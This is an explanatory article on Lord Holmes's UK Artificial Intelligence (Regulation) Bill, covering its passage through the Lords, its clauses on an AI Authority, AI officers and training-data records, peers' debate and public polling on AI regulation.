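# Lord Holmes's Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill of 2025 and the argument over a UK AI law

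## The bill's course through Parliament

The Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill is a proposed UK law that would make ministers create an AI Authority, a public body to coordinate existing regulators on artificial intelligence and find gaps between them. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative member of the House of Lords, has introduced it twice. The Lords passed his first bill in May 2024, but it fell later that month, before the House of Commons had taken it up, because the prime minister called a general election. He reintroduced it on 4 March 2025. It had only a first reading, which is a formality, and lapsed when the parliamentary session ended on 29 April 2026.

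### Private members' bills

A private member's bill is one introduced by a member of either House who is not a minister. It must pass the same stages as a government bill but gets far less time, because the government controls most of the parliamentary timetable. In the Lords, private members' bills ordinarily get one sitting Friday a month, according to UK Parliament's *Private Members' bills*. A ballot at the start of each parliamentary session, which usually lasts about a year, selects 25 bills and sets the order in which peers introduce them. Other peers can introduce bills once those 25 have been introduced.

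The Hansard Society's *Private Members' Bills* (2019) describes the stages in the Lords. At first reading the sponsor asks leave to introduce the bill, and the House normally agrees without debate. At second reading peers debate its general principles and a minister responds; votes are unusual. Peers then propose amendments in committee and at report stage, and can still amend the bill at third reading. The sponsor must agree a date for second reading and each later stage with the Government Whips Office, which manages business in the Lords. A bill that passes the Lords goes to the Commons, where an MP must adopt it and it starts again from first reading. It can receive Royal Assent and become an Act only when both Houses have agreed on the same text.

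Very few private members' bills become law. The Institute for Government's *Private members' bills* counts more than 2,500 between 2010 and 2024, of which 110 became law, including five that had started in the Lords. Bills from the Lords have no priority in the Commons over those introduced by MPs, and they often arrive late in the session, behind bills already waiting. A bill that involves new public spending also needs a money resolution in the Commons. Only the government can move one, so ministers can stop a bill by not doing so. Lord Holmes's bill would presumably have needed a money resolution to cover the cost of its new AI Authority.

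Peers introduce private members' bills because even one that never becomes law draws attention to a subject and obliges a minister to answer for the government's policy on it. Such a bill can therefore still have some effect on the law.

Prorogation, the formal act that closes a session of Parliament, ends nearly all outstanding business, including bills that have not received Royal Assent. Ministers can use a "carry-over motion" to let some government bills resume in the next session at the stage they had reached. UK Parliament's *Carrying bills over to another session* explains that this is available only for government bills that did not begin in the Lords. Lord Holmes's bill is not a government bill and it began in the Lords, so it cannot be carried over. A peer whose bill falls at prorogation has to introduce a new one in the next session and start again at first reading, even if the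 wording is identical.

### The white paper behind the bill

Lord Holmes wrote the bill in answer to a policy that the Conservative government of Rishi Sunak had set out in March 2023, in a white paper (a formal statement of government policy) called *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. The government proposed neither an AI statute nor an AI regulator. It left AI to the bodies that already supervised particular industries or subjects, such as Ofcom for communications and the Information Commissioner's Office for personal data. Each would deal with AI inside its own remit, and five principles would keep them roughly in line with one another:

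- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability, meaning that people can learn when and how a system reaches its decisions
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress, meaning that people whom a decision harms can challenge it and obtain a remedy

No Act required regulators to apply the principles. The government relied on requests, publicity and central coordination. Viscount Camrose, then a junior minister at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, reported progress to the Lords in May 2024, in a debate republished from Hansard by the website Parallel Parliament. Ministers had written to the main regulators in February asking what they were doing about AI, and had published the replies online on 1 May. The department had taken steps to set up a team to monitor cross-sector risks, and was designing a steering committee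 of regulators and officials. In April the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, through which several regulators work together, had opened a trial advice service for firms whose products fall under more than one of them. The government had made up to £2 million available for the service.

Much of this resembles the job Lord Holmes wanted to give the AI Authority. His bill also adopts the five principles, as the list in SCL's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill has first reading in the House of Lords* (2023) shows. The bill therefore shares the white paper's aims and its reliance on existing regulators, but rests on the view that principles and coordination need a statute behind them to work.

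### The first bill, 2023–24

The Lords held its ballot for private members' bills on 9 November 2023, a week after the UK hosted the AI Safety Summit, an international meeting on the risks of advanced AI, at Bletchley Park. Lord Holmes's bill came out "near the top", according to Chris Holmes' *Private Members’ Bill to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*. He introduced it on 22 November, two days after the first of the session's ballot bills. It had its second reading on Friday 22 March 2024, and he later described the voice of the House that day as positive and "almost unified".

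The bill had no committee stage in the Lords. On 24 April Lord Holmes told the House that nobody had tabled an amendment or asked to speak in committee, according to the Hansard text in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2024). Peers agreed to discharge the "order of commitment", the instruction that would have sent the bill to committee, and it went straight to third reading. This is routine for a bill without amendments, but it means the Lords passed the bill without going through its nine clauses one by one. Its passage is therefore better evidence that peers wanted some kind of legislation than that they had examined this text and found it sound.

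Third reading took thirteen minutes on the morning of Friday 10 May. Peers made a "privilege amendment", standard wording acknowledging that decisions about public money belong to the Commons. Labour's spokesman welcomed the bill's principles, while Viscount Camrose repeated that the government did not support it. The House passed the bill without a vote and sent it to the Commons.

No MP took up the bill in the time that remained, so it did not have a first reading in the Commons. Under the standing order in UK Parliament's *Bills brought from the Lords* (2003), a bill from the Lords has its Commons first reading when an MP tells the clerks that he or she will take charge of it, and the Commons then orders it to be printed. UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2023), a data page last updated on 29 May 2024, shows the bill still in the Lords and lists no Commons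 print among its papers.

On 22 May, twelve days after the Lords had finished with the bill, Sunak announced an election for 4 July. A two-day "wash-up" followed, in which the parties settle which bills to hurry into law. Parliament was then prorogued on Friday 24 May and dissolved on Thursday 30 May, according to a statement by the Welsh minister Rebecca Evans (2024). Lord Holmes has since said that his bill fell at dissolution. Strictly, it fell six days earlier, when prorogation closed the session. UK Parliament's *The Egg Timer*, a calendar kept by the Commons librarians, places 30 May after the session's end. The difference had no practical effect, since a private member's bill cannot survive either event.

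The bill would probably not have become law even without the election. It would still have needed an MP to sponsor it and, most likely, a money resolution from a government that had just declined to support it, and it would have had to wait behind MPs' own bills.

### The second bill, 2025–26

Labour won the election after promising binding regulation of AI, and the new Parliament's first session opened on 9 July 2024. Lord Holmes reintroduced his bill almost eight months later, on 4 March 2025, declaring an interest as an adviser to a company called Socially Recruited. The Lords gave the bill its first reading without debate and ordered it to be printed as HL Bill 76.

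He explained the timing in an interview for Computing's *Artificial Intelligence regulation bill introduced in House of Lords*, a trade-press article published that day. He complained that Labour had promised binding rules before the election but had since changed course, "siding instead with the US and Big Tech". He told the Press Association that he had thought a law urgent in November 2023 and thought it more urgent now, but that the government was moving the other way. He said Labour had promised AI regulation in its manifesto and again in the King's Speech, the statement of a government's plans that opens a session, "and since then all has gone quiet".

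In arguing for the bill, Lord Holmes cited the UK's refusal in February to sign the closing declaration of the AI Action Summit in Paris. The UK, which joined the United States in refusing, said the declaration offered too little "practical clarity" about global governance. LBC's *Government urged to bring forward AI regulations which put ‘humans at heart’* (2025) reported the refusal alongside another decision from the same month. Ministers had renamed the AI Safety Institute, the government body that studies advanced models, as the AI Security Institute and shifted its focus to crime and national security. Its work would no longer cover bias or freedom of speech.

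Bias was one of the problems Lord Holmes most wanted a law to address. The week before he introduced the bill, he published a report on eight people whom AI already affects: a jobseeker, a teacher, a teenager, a scam victim, a benefit claimant, a creative worker, a voter and a transplant patient. For each he described a problem and the part of his bill that would deal with it. In the jobseeker's case, employers increasingly use AI in recruitment, but no UK law deals specifically with AI in employment decisions. A system trained on years of male-skewed hiring may mark women down, and an applicant may have no way to find out. These are everyday harms from ordinary products, unlike the catastrophic risks that had dominated much of the public discussion of AI.

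The bill got modest coverage, the warmest of it in the trade press. Computing quoted Lord Holmes at length and no critics, and captioned its main picture with a call to act now on AI safety and ethics. The Press Association's story, which LBC carried six days after the first reading, included the government's reply that ministers remained committed to legislation and would open a public consultation "in due course". Whittaker was more guarded in *AI Regulations for the UK?*, a note for the law firm Burges Salmon, telling clients that relatively few private members' bills in the Lords become law.

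The 2025 bill did not reach a debate. UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025) still listed first reading as its only stage in August 2026. Lack of time does not explain this well, because nearly fourteen months of an unusually long session remained when Lord Holmes introduced the bill, and his first bill had gone from introduction to second reading in four months. But the first bill had a high place in the ballot, while a bill introduced in March 2025 could only be debated on one of the remaining Fridays, by agreement with the whips of a government that was promising its own bill.

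On 17 November 2025, Lord Holmes asked ministers in the Lords when they would publish their consultation and when a bill would follow (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Legislation Debate*, 2025). More than eight months had passed since the promise of a consultation "in due course". In a one-page briefing for parliamentarians dated 3 February 2026, he was still calling for a "cross-cutting, principles-based, outcomes-focused AI Bill", and he directed readers to the 2023 version for the bill's text (Holmes, *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill*, 2026).

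The first session ended on 29 April 2026, when Parliament was prorogued until 13 May (Hansard text at Parallel Parliament, 2026). HL Bill 76 had not received Royal Assent and could not be carried over, so it fell that day.

Lord Holmes does not appear to have introduced the bill a third time under the same title, though he could have put similar proposals into a bill with another name. In mid-November 2026, UK Parliament's *Parliamentary Bills*, an alphabetical index of the new session's bills, listed nothing between the Artificial Intelligence (Consent and Misuse) Bill and the Artificial Superintelligence Bill, where his would have appeared. Those two bills are separate measures that began in the Commons, and both were still waiting for a second reading.

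## What the bill would do, and what changed in 2025

UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]*, which Lord Holmes introduced in November 2023, has nine clauses and fills five pages. It would change very little on the day it became law, because most of it requires the Secretary of State, the senior minister responsible, to make further law through regulations. These would create the AI Authority, require businesses to appoint AI officers, and set rules on training data, labelling and audit. Parliament can approve or reject regulations but almost never amends them.

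Ministers "must" make these regulations, but a campaigner who asked a court to review a long delay could not point to a deadline in the bill. Ministers would have to consult the AI Authority before making regulations on officers, training data, labels or audit, so none of those duties could begin until the Authority existed.

### The AI Authority

Clause 1 gives the Authority 11 functions:

- ensure that "relevant regulators" take account of AI
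- ensure that those regulators take a consistent approach to it
- analyse gaps in regulators' responsibilities for AI
- coordinate a review of existing law, including product safety, privacy and consumer protection
- monitor how well the regulatory framework works, including whether its principles support innovation
- assess and monitor risks from AI across the economy
- look ahead to new trends in AI, partly by consulting the industry
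- support test beds and sandboxes
- accredit independent AI auditors
- educate businesses and the public
- promote compatibility with other countries' rules

Most of these amount to watching, reviewing and advising. Clause 1 does not let the Authority give orders to regulators, demand documents from companies or fine anyone, although it uses the word "ensure". Regulations would have to settle the Authority's size, budget, membership and independence from ministers, which the clause also leaves out. The bill allows ministers to charge fees but does not require them to, though the Bishop of Worcester expected industry to fund the Authority.

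In the debate recorded in Hansard's *Second Reading* (2024), Lord Holmes told peers that he was not proposing a "do-it-all, huge, cumbersome regulator" and that the Authority's scope would be not much bigger than that of the coordinating unit the government was already setting up. Other peers read the clause differently. Lord Ranger thought the list of functions overambitious and said the Authority would need "vast cross-cutting capability and resources". Lord Fairfax backed the bill because he wanted a single, expert and very well-funded AI regulator. Lord Holmes's account fits the text best because the Authority would have almost nothing to enforce, but a minister could use the same clause to create a larger or smaller body.

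The bill does not define "relevant regulators". When Lord Davies of Brixton asked what the phrase meant, Lord Holmes admitted that he was "probably" making it do "some quite heavy lifting". He meant all the economic regulators and every regulator in a sector where people develop, deploy or use AI, which would cover most regulators. Lord Young of Cookham had looked in the white paper for a list of the UK's regulators and found none, and Lord Holmes asked the minister to supply one. Lord Young thought the bill's gap analysis was worth saving even if the rest of the bill failed.

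### The 14 principles

Clause 2 lists 14 principles, five of which come from the 2023 white paper. Three concern businesses, which should be transparent about their AI, test it thoroughly and obey the law. Five concern AI itself: it should comply with equalities legislation, be inclusive by design, avoid unlawful discrimination, meet the needs of poorer, older and disabled people, and generate data that others can find and reuse. The last is that the burden of a rule should be proportionate to its benefits and the risk involved, and that regulators should consider its effect on the UK's competitiveness.

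The Authority "must have regard to" these principles, which in law means it has to consider them properly but can depart from them for good reason. *The relaunched UK AI Regulation Bill* (2025), a client note from the law firm Clyde & Co, describes businesses as adhering to the white paper principles, but clause 2 places the duty only on the Authority, not on businesses or existing regulators. Viscount Camrose, the minister who opposed the bill, told peers that the government expected eventually to give regulators a legal duty to have regard to the principles, a tentative plan that went further than the bill on this one point.

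Lord Holmes answered the complaint that his bill would burden small firms by pointing to proportionality. He told peers that it ran through all the principles and that the officer requirement "must be subject to" it. The drafting does not quite achieve this, because ministers, not the Authority, would make the regulations on officers, and clause 2 does not bind ministers. The Authority could only advise ministers on proportionality when they consulted it.

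Two peers who supported the bill wanted a different balance. Baroness Moyo worried that the Authority would treat innovation as a secondary aim and develop a culture of avoiding risk. Clause 2's reference to competitiveness and the Authority's duty to support sandboxes partly meet her concern. Baroness Kidron wanted to add children's rights, employment rights and a public interest test. She also wanted to make clear that material that is already criminal, such as child sexual abuse imagery, remains so when AI produces it.

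### Sandboxes and AI officers

Clause 3 requires the Authority to work with regulators to build regulatory sandboxes, in which firms test new products on real customers at small scale under supervision. Lord Holmes took the idea from a UK scheme for financial technology that began in 2016, which he said more than 50 jurisdictions had copied. The definition still reads like a rule for finance because it refers to "authorised firms" and "regulated activities", which suits banks and insurers but not the many businesses that need no authorisation to operate. The clause does not exempt a firm in a sandbox from any existing law.

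Clause 4 would require ministers to make regulations under which "any business which develops, deploys or uses AI" must designate an AI officer. The officer would have to ensure that the business uses AI in a safe, ethical, unbiased and non-discriminatory way and, "so far as reasonably practicable", that the data it uses is unbiased. The duty covering the use of AI has no such qualification. The bill does not define "ethical" or set out what qualifications an officer needs, whom the officer reports to, or what happens if the officer fails in these duties.

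The requirement to have an officer has no size threshold, so it would cover a sole trader who uses a chatbot to write invoices. Lord Holmes replied that the officer is "not a person but a role", and that in a start-up the role need not be a full-time job. That would reduce the cost, but every business would still have the duty. Ministers could rewrite the officer's duties by regulations, but the bill does not clearly let them exempt small firms. Viscount Camrose said it was too soon to require officers even at companies developing the most capable systems, and that the burden would be disproportionate for most uses of AI. Baroness Kidron took the opposite view. She said the head of a professional body for privacy specialists had argued to her that the world would need hundreds of thousands of AI professionals and that the UK was very well placed to produce them.

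The same clause would amend the Companies Act 2006 to make companies report on their use of AI and on the name and activities of their AI officer. Lord Holmes described this as a kind of reporting that any business understands. But the provision it would amend, section 414C(7), applies only to quoted companies, broadly those with shares on a major stock exchange, so most of the millions of businesses that would need an AI officer would not have to name one publicly. The amendment would also take effect as soon as the bill became law, so quoted companies would have to report on their AI officers before any regulations required them to have one.

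### Training data, labels and audit

Clause 5 is the most demanding part of the bill, and all of it depends on regulations that ministers would have to make. Those regulations would require anyone involved in training AI to give the Authority a record of all the third-party data and intellectual property used, and to assure the Authority that they used the material with informed consent and in line with copyright law.

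To show why such records matter, Lord Freyberg, who spoke for visual artists, cited a leak from January 2024. It listed more than 16,000 artists whose work the image generator Midjourney had allegedly used without their consent. Clause 5 would have required Midjourney to give the Authority a record, but the Authority would have no duty to publish it or show it to the artists.

The effect of the consent rule would depend on ministers, whose regulations could require express consent (opt-in) or treat silence as consent (opt-out). Under an opt-out rule, a developer could use a photograph unless the photographer had objected. In *8 Realities, 8 Billion Reasons to Regulate*, Holmes (2025) reported creators' complaint that opting out is slow and technically difficult, and cited a survey of authors in which only 7% had given permission for AI developers to use their work. His own bill would nevertheless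 let a minister choose that system. It also contains no duty to pay creators, though Lord Freyberg said artists would have welcomed one. Lord Holmes had told peers that the bill would stop companies taking creative work without consent or payment, but creators would still depend on copyright law for payment, and Lord Freyberg said it was unclear how that law applies to AI training.

The record-keeping duty applies to "any person", which on its face includes a student training a small model for coursework. Ministers could exempt students and hobbyists, because regulations on this duty, unlike those under clause 4, "may make different provision for different cases".

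The bill would require anyone supplying a product or service "involving AI" to give customers "clear and unambiguous health warnings", labels and a chance to consent in advance. Lord Ranger said that compulsory health warnings were a poor way to begin building public trust in AI. Viscount Camrose objected that nobody had yet proved that a labelling technology could work at scale. His objection is strong for AI-generated images and text, where a label must survive copying and editing, but much weaker for a notice telling bank customers that AI helps decide on their loans. The bill does not specify which kind of label it means.

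Businesses that develop, deploy or use AI would also have to let auditors accredited by the Authority examine their systems, but the bill does not oblige anyone to commission an audit or publish the results.

Clause 5 also contains a drafting slip. It places the labelling and audit duties within the duty on people who train AI, although they apply to different people, so the sentence does not make sense as printed. A committee would probably have caught this, but the bill never reached committee stage.

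The bill's audit provision comes closest to a check on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. No clause requires a developer to obtain a licence, register a model or pass a safety test before release. The bill's principles include thorough testing, but only the Authority must have regard to it. Lord Fairfax, who supported the bill, quoted a statement by Western and Chinese scientists calling for governments to register models above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. The bill does not create such a register, though ministers and the Authority could recommend one later.

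### Public engagement and the definition of AI

Clause 6 would require the Authority to run a long-term programme of public engagement on the opportunities and risks of AI, and to consult people on how best to do this. Lord Holmes called it probably the most important clause in the bill, because he thought people would not trust AI unless they had a say in it. He cited Taiwan's Alignment Assemblies, in which members of the public deliberate on AI policy. The duty would need no further regulations once the Authority had been created, but the Authority would not have to act on what people told it.

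Clause 7 defines AI as technology that enables a device or software to perceive its environment through data, interpret that data using automated processing "designed to approximate cognitive abilities", and make recommendations, predictions or decisions, all in pursuit of an objective. Lord Holmes said he had drawn this "deliberately broadly" and that peers should debate it. The definition could plausibly cover a spam filter or a spellchecker. Its breadth matters because the bill would require any business using AI to have an officer and any product involving AI to carry a warning. It would do little harm if the bill only created an Authority to study AI.

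The definition also covers generative AI, which the clause limits to "deep or large language models" that can produce text and other material. Midjourney is a deep learning system but not primarily a language model, so a court would have to decide whether "deep" covers any deep learning model or only language models. That decision would matter a great deal to the artists Lord Freyberg spoke for.

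### Regulations, penalties and the power to rewrite the bill

Clause 8 governs how ministers make the regulations. It allows regulations to create offences and impose fees, penalties and fines. The bill itself creates no offence and sets no maximum fine, so a company could ignore its aims without penalty until ministers made regulations.

Both Houses would have to approve regulations under the bill that create or change the Authority, amend the principles or impose penalties or fees. Other regulations would become law unless one House voted to annul them. A minister could therefore require every business in the country to appoint an AI officer without a vote in Parliament, provided the regulations carried no penalty. Ministers would also have to lay regulations that apply to Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland before the relevant devolved legislature. Lord Holmes told peers that such regulations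 would have to "go through" those bodies, but the bill does not require their approval.

Clause 9 extends the bill to the whole UK and brings it into force on the day it becomes law.

Ministers could also use regulations to change the bill after it had passed. They could dissolve the Authority or rewrite its functions, after consulting whomever they considered appropriate. The House of Lords Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee, which checks whether bills hand too much law-making power to ministers, drew the House's attention to this in its *4th Report of Session 2023–24* (December 2023). It called the bill a framework bill, meaning one that leaves much of the detail to regulations. It found that ministers could rewrite the principles and the definition of a sandbox as well as the Authority's functions, and concluded that they had "wide powers to rewrite significant parts of the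 Bill". The committee did not discuss clause 4, which contains a similar power over the duties of AI officers and the new wording in the Companies Act.

The committee acknowledged that peers who bring private members' bills lack the professional drafters available to ministers, and it did not recommend a specific change. Data Protection Report's *Artificial intelligence regulation bill* (2023), a law firm's commentary, had similarly criticised the bill in November for leaving important matters to the Secretary of State rather than Parliament.

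Under the bill, a government that disliked the Authority could close it with a vote in each House, without passing another Act. Ministers would not need that power to update the principles. There is a reasonable case for letting them amend the law by regulations, because this makes it less likely to go out of date. Viscount Camrose argued that an early AI law could do so quickly. Lord Kirkhope, who supported the bill, wanted a new tier of legislation that could change faster still.

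### A rejected job applicant

Lord Holmes often uses the example of a job applicant. Suppose a graduate applies to a company whose AI shortlisting tool has learned from years of mostly male hiring. The tool gives her a low score, and she gets no interview. Holmes argued that clauses 1, 2 and 4 could help someone in her position.

Under clause 1, the Authority could study AI in recruitment and report that no regulator takes clear responsibility for it. Lord Clement-Jones told peers that private-sector workplaces had no effective regulator. The Authority could recommend a remedy for applicants in general, but the bill gives it no power to investigate an individual applicant's complaint or overturn the decision. The principles in clause 2 include fairness, contestability and redress, but a prospective employer would have no duty to follow them.

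Clause 4 would probably help the applicant most. The employer would need an officer responsible for preventing biased use of the tool, and a conscientious officer might find the fault before she applied. If she suspected bias afterwards, she could write to the officer, but only a quoted company would have to publish the officer's name, and the officer would have no duty to reply.

The labelling rule in clause 5 might not cover the applicant, because it protects "customers". The employer is the customer of the company that sells the tool, and the applicant is not obviously a customer of either. An accredited auditor could examine the tool and find that it marks women down, but she would have no right to demand an audit or see the findings. If regulations created a fine, the employer would pay it to the state, not to her.

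The bill therefore might make her rejection less likely, but it gives her no right to sue or appeal. She would have to rely on existing law. She could bring a discrimination claim under the Equality Act 2010, and data protection law gives people some rights to contest significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Under either law, she would have difficulty finding out what the tool did. In a February briefing, *The Urgent Need for UK AI Legislation*, Holmes (2026) listed unclear or missing routes to explanation, challenge and redress among the failings of current policy. His bill would make redress a principle for the Authority to consider, but would not itself create a way to obtain it.

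### The 2025 text

Whittaker told Burges Salmon's clients that the bill Lord Holmes reintroduced in March 2025 "remains the same" as the one from November 2023. The long title, the formal statement of a bill's purpose, is identical. Clyde & Co described the same definition of AI, white paper principles and AI officer. Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Act 2025 including establishment of AI Authority* (2025), an entry in a database of technology laws, includes the minister's power to dissolve the Authority and the requirement for every company using AI to have an officer. It dates the proposed Act 2025 instead of 2024. None of these accounts mentions a substantive difference. The week before he reintroduced the bill, Lord Holmes had reprinted the 2023 clauses in full, with the old year still in the title.

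Lord Holmes had apparently not addressed the drafting criticisms in the year between the two bills. The officer requirement still applied to businesses of every size, and ministers could still close the Authority by regulations. He may have intended to deal with such points in committee, as he had suggested for the definition of AI, but the second bill never reached that stage.

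## The case for a general AI law and an AI Authority

Lord Holmes gave peers three reasons to legislate when he opened the March 2024 debate, according to Hansard. The social reason was that AI could greatly improve services such as education and health care, and he cited early results from an NHS breast-screening programme in Grampian. The democratic reason was that deepfakes and misinformation could destroy trust in a year when 40% of the world's democracies were holding elections. The economic reason was that he wanted the UK to share in the growth from AI, and he quoted an estimate by the accountancy firm PwC that AI would add 14%, or $15.7 trillion, to the world economy by 2030.

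A minister could accept all of these reasons to take AI seriously and still oppose the bill. Lord Holmes argues for legislation on the grounds of trust. He thinks people will not trust AI if they do not know when it affects them and have no say in it, and that businesses invest more readily when they know the rules.

He also answered those who thought it too early to legislate by asking what ministers would know in 12 months about citizens' rights, consumer protection or intellectual property that they did not know already. This is a good question, because people refused a loan will still have an interest in knowing why, however quickly AI models change.

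Lord Holmes also did not think a law would soon be out of date. The EU's AI Act ran to 892 pages, but he believed the UK could pass a short set of principles and let the courts develop them case by case, as they do with the common law. But his bill would give the courts few chances to do this, because judges can develop a principle only when someone brings a case that depends on it, and clause 2 applies the principles only to the AI Authority.

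### Whether clear rules help investment

Lord Holmes calls the choice between regulation and innovation a false one. In a Lords debate on 4 June 2026 (Hansard, 2026), he said that telecoms regulation decades ago had been a "key enabler" of British business. Lord Clement-Jones, the Liberal Democrat spokesman, had told peers in 2024 that companies need clarity, certainty and consistency to develop and adopt AI. In the same debate, the Labour peer Viscount Chandos cited a representative of the drug company Merck, who had told a Lords committee that the life sciences industry thrives in countries with strong regulation.

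The argument is plausible, since a hospital that cannot tell who would be responsible for a faulty diagnostic tool may decide not to buy one, but the evidence for it is thin. PwC estimated what AI would add to the economy, not what regulation would add. Drug companies benefit from strict approval partly because patients cannot judge a medicine for themselves. People cannot judge some AI products for themselves either, but they can judge others, such as a spellchecker. Telecoms regulation in the 1980s restrained a former state monopoly so that competitors could enter the market, whereas Lord Holmes's bill has no comparable powers over competition. A comparison of investment before and after a country passed a general AI law would be better evidence, but supporters offered no such comparison in either debate.

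### The eight situations

In *8 Realities*, Lord Holmes described eight people, whom he called archetypes drawn from real situations. These examples show what kinds of harm AI can do, but not how often those harms happen.

One example is a benefit claimant whose universal credit has stopped, possibly because of an algorithm's mistake, and who can't find out how the decision was made or where to appeal. Lord Holmes cited an investigation by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, which found that an algorithm had wrongly flagged 200,000 housing benefit claimants for possible fraud or error. The Department for Work and Pensions had tested its systems for unfair outcomes only by age, gender and pregnancy.

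Another is a young woman who has waited 25 months for a liver. Since 2018 the NHS has offered most livers from brain-dead donors using a score that predicts how much each patient would benefit. The score counts only the first five years of survival, because longer records were not available when statisticians built it, so it ignores the extra decades a young patient might live. Lord Holmes acknowledged early evidence that the scheme was meeting its aims of reducing deaths on the waiting list and adding years of life.

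The other cases are more varied. An employee sends £200,000 to fraudsters after a call that seems to come from the boss. A boy of 14 comes to trust a chatbot more than any person. A headteacher hopes AI will ease a staffing crisis but does not know which products work. A voter cannot tell what is genuine. However, Lord Holmes reported research that found only 16 viral cases of AI misinformation in the UK and no meaningful effect on election results. The remaining two of the eight cases concern a jobseeker and a photographer.

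The cases are most persuasive as a group. They involve banks, schools, hospitals, employers, a government department and technology companies. The Information Commissioner's Office and the equality regulator cover all of these, but the first deals only with personal data and the second only with equality and human rights. No regulator is responsible for every kind of harm AI can do in them. In June 2026 Lord Holmes asked the minister what happens in a field with no competent regulator, and how people could expect consistent treatment when they meet AI in health, education, tax and benefits.

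His bill would help some of the eight much more than others. Fraudsters would ignore a labelling rule. The duty to appoint an AI officer applies to businesses, so it would not cover the Department for Work and Pensions. He relied on the principles in clause 2 to help the benefit claimant, but those would not bind the department either. He also pointed readers to Lord Clement-Jones's separate bill on algorithms in the public sector.

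### The argument against "domain specific" rules

In his briefing of February 2026, Lord Holmes criticised the government's preference for "domain specific" regulation, in which each regulator deals with AI in its own field. He argued that many of these regulators have no AI expertise and that companies can ignore voluntary principles. He also complained that the government had not made clear what it meant by UK "sovereignty" over AI and data.

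His best point was that ministers had already indicated they might need new laws on frontier AI, copyright, chatbots and the AI Growth Lab, a proposed scheme for testing products under relaxed rules. If so, Parliament will be legislating on AI anyway, and will have to choose between one general law and several separate ones. Baroness Kidron had made a similar point in 2024. She accepted that dealing with AI sector by sector might be better, but said it would take "an enormous legislative push", and that the digital bills then before Parliament all ignored the risks.

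Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd, a former Lord Chief Justice, argued for consistent rules across sectors. He told peers in 2024 that 19th-century courts had sometimes made the mistake of creating separate rules for individual markets, and he did not want regulators to repeat it. He wanted a few simple rules and an independent body to oversee them, but not another large statutory regulator like the one for financial markets, which he said would make businesses "recoil in horror". He suggested self-regulation supported by the courts and Parliament. By June 2026 he had moved towards a stronger body and called for one set of principles, "preferably with a single regulator". He said other sectors face exactly the same problems with AI as lawyers do, including confidentiality, bias, copyright and data storage.

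This is probably the best argument for a general law, but Lord Thomas accepted that sectors would need their own adjustments, and much of the difficulty lies in those. A principle of fairness applies to the liver scheme, for example, but doctors and the public would still have to decide whether a fair system saves the most years of life or gives every patient an equal chance.

Lord Young of Cookham used schools to show how hard it is to find out who is responsible for AI. The Department for Education is in charge of education, Ofsted inspects schools, Ofqual oversees exams and the Office for Students covers universities. He asked which of them was looking at AI that marks homework or tutors children at home, and what would happen if it got something wrong. An official list of regulators and their duties would help answer him, and ministers could publish one without an Act. If a statutory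 Authority kept the list, a later government could not quietly stop updating it.

### Powers, artists and risk

Baroness Kidron's main complaint was that the government could watch for dangers but not prevent them. She quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of data and AI on society and had called the government's approach "all eyes, no hands". As an example, she cited a set of images used to train popular image generators. Stanford researchers had identified hundreds of known pictures of child sexual abuse in it, and the people who compiled the set had not used free tools that could have detected them. She also repeated the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton's warning that if governments waited, the few companies that control the technology would set the rules.

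A law requiring developers to screen their training data would directly address her example. Lord Holmes's bill has no such requirement, and because his Authority would mostly watch and advise, her criticism of the government also applies to much of his bill.

Lord Freyberg argued that artists should receive credit and payment when developers train AI on their work. He cited a survey by DACS, a copyright society for artists, in which 74% of 1,000 artists and their representatives were concerned about this use of their work, though worried artists may have been more likely to respond. He also described an artist who wanted to distribute a piece made partly with generative AI on a well-known platform. The platform asked for the AI component to be removed because it did not want the legal risk. Unclear law can therefore harm artists who want to use AI as well as those who object to it. But Parliament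 could fix this through copyright law alone. In January 2025 the Lords voted to add Baroness Kidron's proposals on transparency and redress for creators to a separate data bill.

Lord Clement-Jones called Lord Holmes's bill "a really good start" but wanted to go further. He favoured general rules that become stricter as the risk rises, with further rules for sectors such as finance. Scaling the rules to risk would address one of the main criticisms of Lord Holmes's bill, which treats a sole trader using a chatbot much like a bank. The general rules would apply both to companies that develop AI and to those that adopt it, and would use common standards for risk assessment, audit and monitoring. He hoped other countries would agree to the same standards, so that British developers could sell abroad without repeating their compliance work.

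### What the polls show

Supporters often say that the public is on their side, relying mainly on two figures from the Ada Lovelace Institute. The first is that 72% of people say laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. It comes from *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a study the institute carried out with the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers asked about eight specific uses of AI and took care to include people whom surveys often miss, such as those with low incomes or few digital skills. NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* reports that the fieldwork took place in November 2024 on a panel recruited by random sampling, and the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) gives the sample as 3,513 UK residents.

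The equivalent figure was 62% in the earlier survey, *How do people feel about AI?* (Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute, 2023). That survey sampled more than 4,000 adults in November 2022 and covered only Great Britain. The later one covered the whole UK, but Northern Ireland's population is too small to explain the ten-point rise.

UKAuthority's *Public sees benefits but supports regulation of AI* reported that the earlier survey asked people what would make them more comfortable with AI. The survey did not ask whether they wanted a new Act. The answers support Lord Holmes's view that rules build trust, but someone who wanted Ofcom to enforce existing law more strictly could have given the same answer as someone who wanted an AI Authority.

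The other figure, 89%, is the level of support for an independent AI regulator "equipped with enforcement powers", in the words of CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation*. It comes from a separate, nationally representative poll that the institute ran in late 2025. The institute published the poll a day after the technology minister effectively ruled out a general AI bill for the foreseeable future, according to Hersey (2025).

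Support is this high partly because people readily approve of a safeguard when a pollster mentions no drawback. NatCen reported that 58% of respondents in the November 2024 survey said an independent regulator should be responsible for making sure AI is used safely. Support was lower on a question that mentioned a possible drawback. Lord Clement-Jones told peers in June 2026 that 48% reject lighter rules as a way to keep pace with other countries.

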